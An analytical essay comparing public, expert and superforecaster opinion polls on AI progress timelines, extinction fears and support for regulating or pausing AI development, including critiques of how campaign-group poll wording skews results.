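| Question | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AI has an even chance of completing eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
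| Longest task AI will complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| AI's importance by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale (electricity is 8) | 7.25 | 8.06 | 7.89 |
| Expect a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 42.0% | 57.5% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people better at solving problems | 48.6% | 72.7% | 69.8% |
| Expect AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships | 66.7% | 68.4% | 50.9% |

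The three groups' forecasts for the end of 2026 were almost the same, but their dates for the eight-hour task differed by up to nine years. Going from three hours to eight takes about 1.4 doublings. If the public's two medians describe one typical person, that person expects each doubling to take seven or eight years, an even sharper slowdown than the experts' answers imply. Many members of the public may have assumed that eight hours was a much harder target than three and picked a distant year.

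The public has also changed its mind less than the experts have. Over nine months, its average rating of AI's importance rose by 0.07, about a third as much as theirs.

This pattern holds for most of the panel's forecasts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) compares the two groups' answers to 68 questions. On the questions about what AI will be able to do, the public and the experts agreed only 9% of the time, and the public expected slower progress in 71% of the cases where they differed. The median expert thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median member of the public said 10%.

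Mathematics was an exception. The public gave AI a better chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030 than the experts did, and AI solved two in 2026. But the public may have been more optimistic only because people who don't know how hard these problems are have less reason to doubt that a computer can solve one.

Experts and the public differ more in their hopes for AI than in their timelines. In 2024, 73% of AI experts told Pew that AI would have a positive effect on how people do their jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 23% of US adults. For medical care, the figures were 84% and 44%. Pew's experts had written for or spoken at AI conferences. They had chosen to work on the technology, and many had a stake in its success. Their optimism may reflect these ties to the technology or their greater knowledge of it, and the survey can't distinguish between the two.

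### Polls with much earlier dates

Other polls suggest that the public expects advanced AI sooner than almost any expert does. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49% of Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey, from autumn 2025, thought developers would build expert-level AI within two years. The same share expected superhuman AI within five years. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* gives the American public's median forecasts as two years for AGI and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence.

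These dates are hard to reconcile with the LEAP results. Bryson Gillette described expert-level AI as able to write the software that runs critical infrastructure and to carry out research projects without guidance. An AI like that could easily do a software task that takes a person eight hours. If half the public expects expert-level AI by late 2027, the median date for AI that can do the eight-hour task should not be 2037.

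The questions explain the difference better than news does, because the survey with the later forecast was conducted six months after the other, following further progress. Bryson Gillette's respondents read that four famous companies were already working on expert-level AI, which makes it sound feasible and near. Before answering about superhuman AI, they also read that many researchers thought it might follow within months or weeks. LEAP's respondents had to forecast a technical benchmark that few people outside the field have heard of.

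The answer format also matters. Bryson Gillette offered a list of options, from "already exists" and "1–2 years" to "more than 20 years" and "never", while LEAP asked for a year. People who think ChatGPT already works at an expert's level could choose "already exists", and the 49% may include them. Respondents with no idea might choose the middle of the list, but that was "6–10 years", so the list alone can't explain why half the answers were earlier.

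The samples also differ. LEAP surveys the same members of the public every month, so they have practiced forecasting and thought about AI more often than most people. Bryson Gillette reached people once, online, through text messages and a survey panel.

The Sentience Institute's results show that wording affects people's forecasts. The public's median dates for AGI and human-level AI were three years apart, although most researchers use the two terms to mean roughly the same thing. To a newcomer, "artificial general intelligence" may sound like an ordinary chatbot that can talk about anything, while "human-level" may sound more advanced.

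The public and experts sometimes give the same dates. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults the same questions about when AI would be able to feel and perceive, which isn't the same as AGI. Both groups gave a median of 2050 for the year by which the chance would reach 50%, but that question had no "never" option. Polls that ask only for a year miss doubts about whether something will happen at all. When asked about this separately, the median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never be able to feel and perceive, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

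Many Americans will give a date for AGI if a pollster asks for one, but the date they give depends so much on the question that few can have held a firm view beforehand.

### How many people fear extinction

Recent polls suggest that, when asked, most Americans now accept that AI could cause human extinction, although ControlAI complains that the public is unaware of the risk. The share who accept it varies greatly with the wording of the question.

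The lowest figure below comes from YouGov (2025). The second comes from another YouGov poll, which the Future of Life Institute cites, and the German figure comes from Bitkom's *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026). The last two come from Public First's survey for Politico, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), and from the September release of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

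| What people said | Where and when | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI is among the three likeliest causes of human extinction, chosen from a list | US, August 2025 | 16% |
| They are concerned that AI could end the human race | US, March 2025 | 37% |
| They fear that AI acting by itself could wipe out humanity | Germany, October 2026 | 49% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% |
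| They are concerned about a potential threat to human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% |

Some of the rise is probably real, since the American polls of 2026 followed the summer's accidents and Amodei's essay. But YouGov's two results are only five months apart, and the later is less than half the earlier. In March, people could say they worried about AI as well as other things, while in August they had to rank it against nuclear war, which 55% chose, and climate change, which 34% chose. Someone can call AI a moderate risk and still think several other dangers are worse.

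People can also agree that AI might destroy humanity without knowing anything about the companies' plans. A truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about AI in October 2026 mentioned the film *The Terminator*.

Polls differ on whether older or younger people worry more about AI. In Germany, 61% of people aged 65 or over feared extinction, compared with 34% of those under 30, according to etailment's *KI-Sicherheit* (2026). In the United States, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about how fast AI was developing. The two questions were different, so the countries may not differ in this way.

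### Support for slowing down

Most Americans already wanted stricter control of AI before the warnings of September 2026. In March, 74% told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate it. Annenberg found 65% in late winter and 68% in early summer, a rise small enough to be due to chance.

In an October AP-NORC survey, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans said "too fast". Around eight in ten adults thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

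Support falls when people have to choose between a pause and the benefits of continuing. Public First asked over 2,000 adults in each of six countries to make this choice in mid-September. Between 45% in Germany and 51% in Britain preferred to pause because AI was already good enough and further development was risky, according to IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). Between 31% and 40% wanted to continue for the sake of large benefits. In the United States, 48% chose a pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. The pause option combined two opinions, so it didn't fit people who think AI is not yet good enough but is too dangerous to develop further.

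Very few Americans want to stop AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 US adults in the same week, found that they wanted to slow it down, but most also thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The country can do both only if its lead is large enough for it to slow down and stay ahead, as Amodei believes, or if China slows down too.

Pollsters also get different answers about competition with other countries. In the AP-NORC survey, slightly fewer than half thought it highly important for the government to promote competition with China in AI. In several of Public First's six countries, a majority would accept falling behind other countries if it meant a safer and more responsible approach, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

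A "not sure" option can also change the result. In a 2025 survey of all 50 US states, reported by the AI Index, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough and 27% thought it would go too far. More than a third were not sure. In Annenberg's poll, only 1% had no opinion. Much of the public's support for regulation may therefore be real but weakly held, which would fit how few Americans call technology the country's top problem.

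### Whether that support depends on knowing about AGI

People seem to have reasons for wanting AI regulation besides knowing about AGI. The Quinnipiac, Annenberg and AP-NORC questions above don't mention AGI, superintelligence or the companies' plans, and majorities of 64% to 74% still wanted more regulation or thought development was too fast.

Americans have reasons other than AGI to want AI regulated. In March, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. In Annenberg's summer survey, 69% expected it to harm privacy and 61% expected it to make children less safe online. Support for regulation is therefore poor evidence that someone knows about AGI or opposes it.

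Pollsters haven't measured knowledge of AGI and support for regulation in the same survey, but they have used rougher measures of familiarity. In Annenberg's poll, 71% of people who had not used AI in the past month thought the government had done too little, compared with 63% of heavy users. The groups were small enough that the gap could be due to chance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 50% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who knew hardly anything.

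Bryson Gillette tested people on what AI can already do, rather than relying on self-reports, and grouped them by score. Among high scorers, 79% called the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers. Both groups supported heavily regulated development, but low scorers were more willing to leave decisions to the technology companies.

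People who described their own knowledge as advanced were more like the low scorers. For example, 46% of them supported unrestricted development, compared with 39% of low scorers. Polls that rely on self-rated knowledge may therefore misrepresent what informed people think.

Knowledge about AI seems to make people more worried about its largest risks, but people who know little also want regulation. Telling more people about the companies' goal might strengthen opposition to superintelligence in particular. No one has shown that it would, because the high scorers were also older and more likely to have a degree.

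### Polls by campaign groups

Campaign groups have commissioned most of the polls that name superintelligence, and they have an interest in the answers, though not all of their questions are biased. Bryson Gillette, for example, told respondents that advanced AI was controversial and asked about its benefits as well as its risks. In that survey, 83% thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI.

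Other parts of the survey are weaker. It asked how likely advanced AI was to cause significant harm "if developed without proper safeguards", wording that makes harm sound likely. It also offered the option of not developing superhuman AI until it had been shown to be safe and controllable, and few people would say they wanted it sooner. The Future of Life Institute's headline figure of 64% combines people who chose this option with those who would never allow superhuman AI (30% of the total).

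Many respondents also supported conflicting policies. About 73% supported regulating AI like medicines, with extensive testing before release. Regulating it like software, which companies can usually release without official approval, was also among the three most popular policies. An immediate pause ranked lower with 64% support, so at least 64% must have supported regulating AI like software. At least 37% of respondents (73 + 64 − 100) therefore supported both kinds of regulation. If people agree with most of what a pollster suggests, any single proposal will look popular.

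The institute also reported that only 5% of Americans supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this counted only people who wanted companies to develop advanced AI "as quickly as possible". Others chose development through normal business processes, which is arguably closer to the status quo. For expert-level AI, Bryson Gillette reported that the two groups together made up 17% of adults, which is higher but still low.

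British poll questions can also be ambiguous. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports YouGov polling in which 73% favoured "halting the quick development of superintelligence". Someone who objects only to the speed could agree with that, as could someone who wants a permanent ban. A clearer question gave a lower figure, though still a majority. Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows* reports that 60% of 2,344 British adults supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans.

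Press reports can distort poll results further. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank, commissioned a YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans. Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* reported that 63% wanted regulation to "actively prevent" superintelligence. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* gives the same figure but describes the question as whether regulation should aim to delay superintelligence. Delay and prevention are very different policies, and a reader can't tell which one the 63% had in mind.

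Independent polls give some idea of how much question wording matters. On regulation in general, the campaigners' figure is no higher than the independent one. The Future of Life Institute reported 73% support for strong regulation, and five months later Quinnipiac found that 74% thought the government was doing too little. The gap is large on a pause. In the institute's poll, 64% supported an immediate pause until developers proved AI safe, while Public First found 48% support in the United States a year later. Alarm about AI was much greater by then, but Public First asked respondents to weigh a pause against the benefits of continuing.
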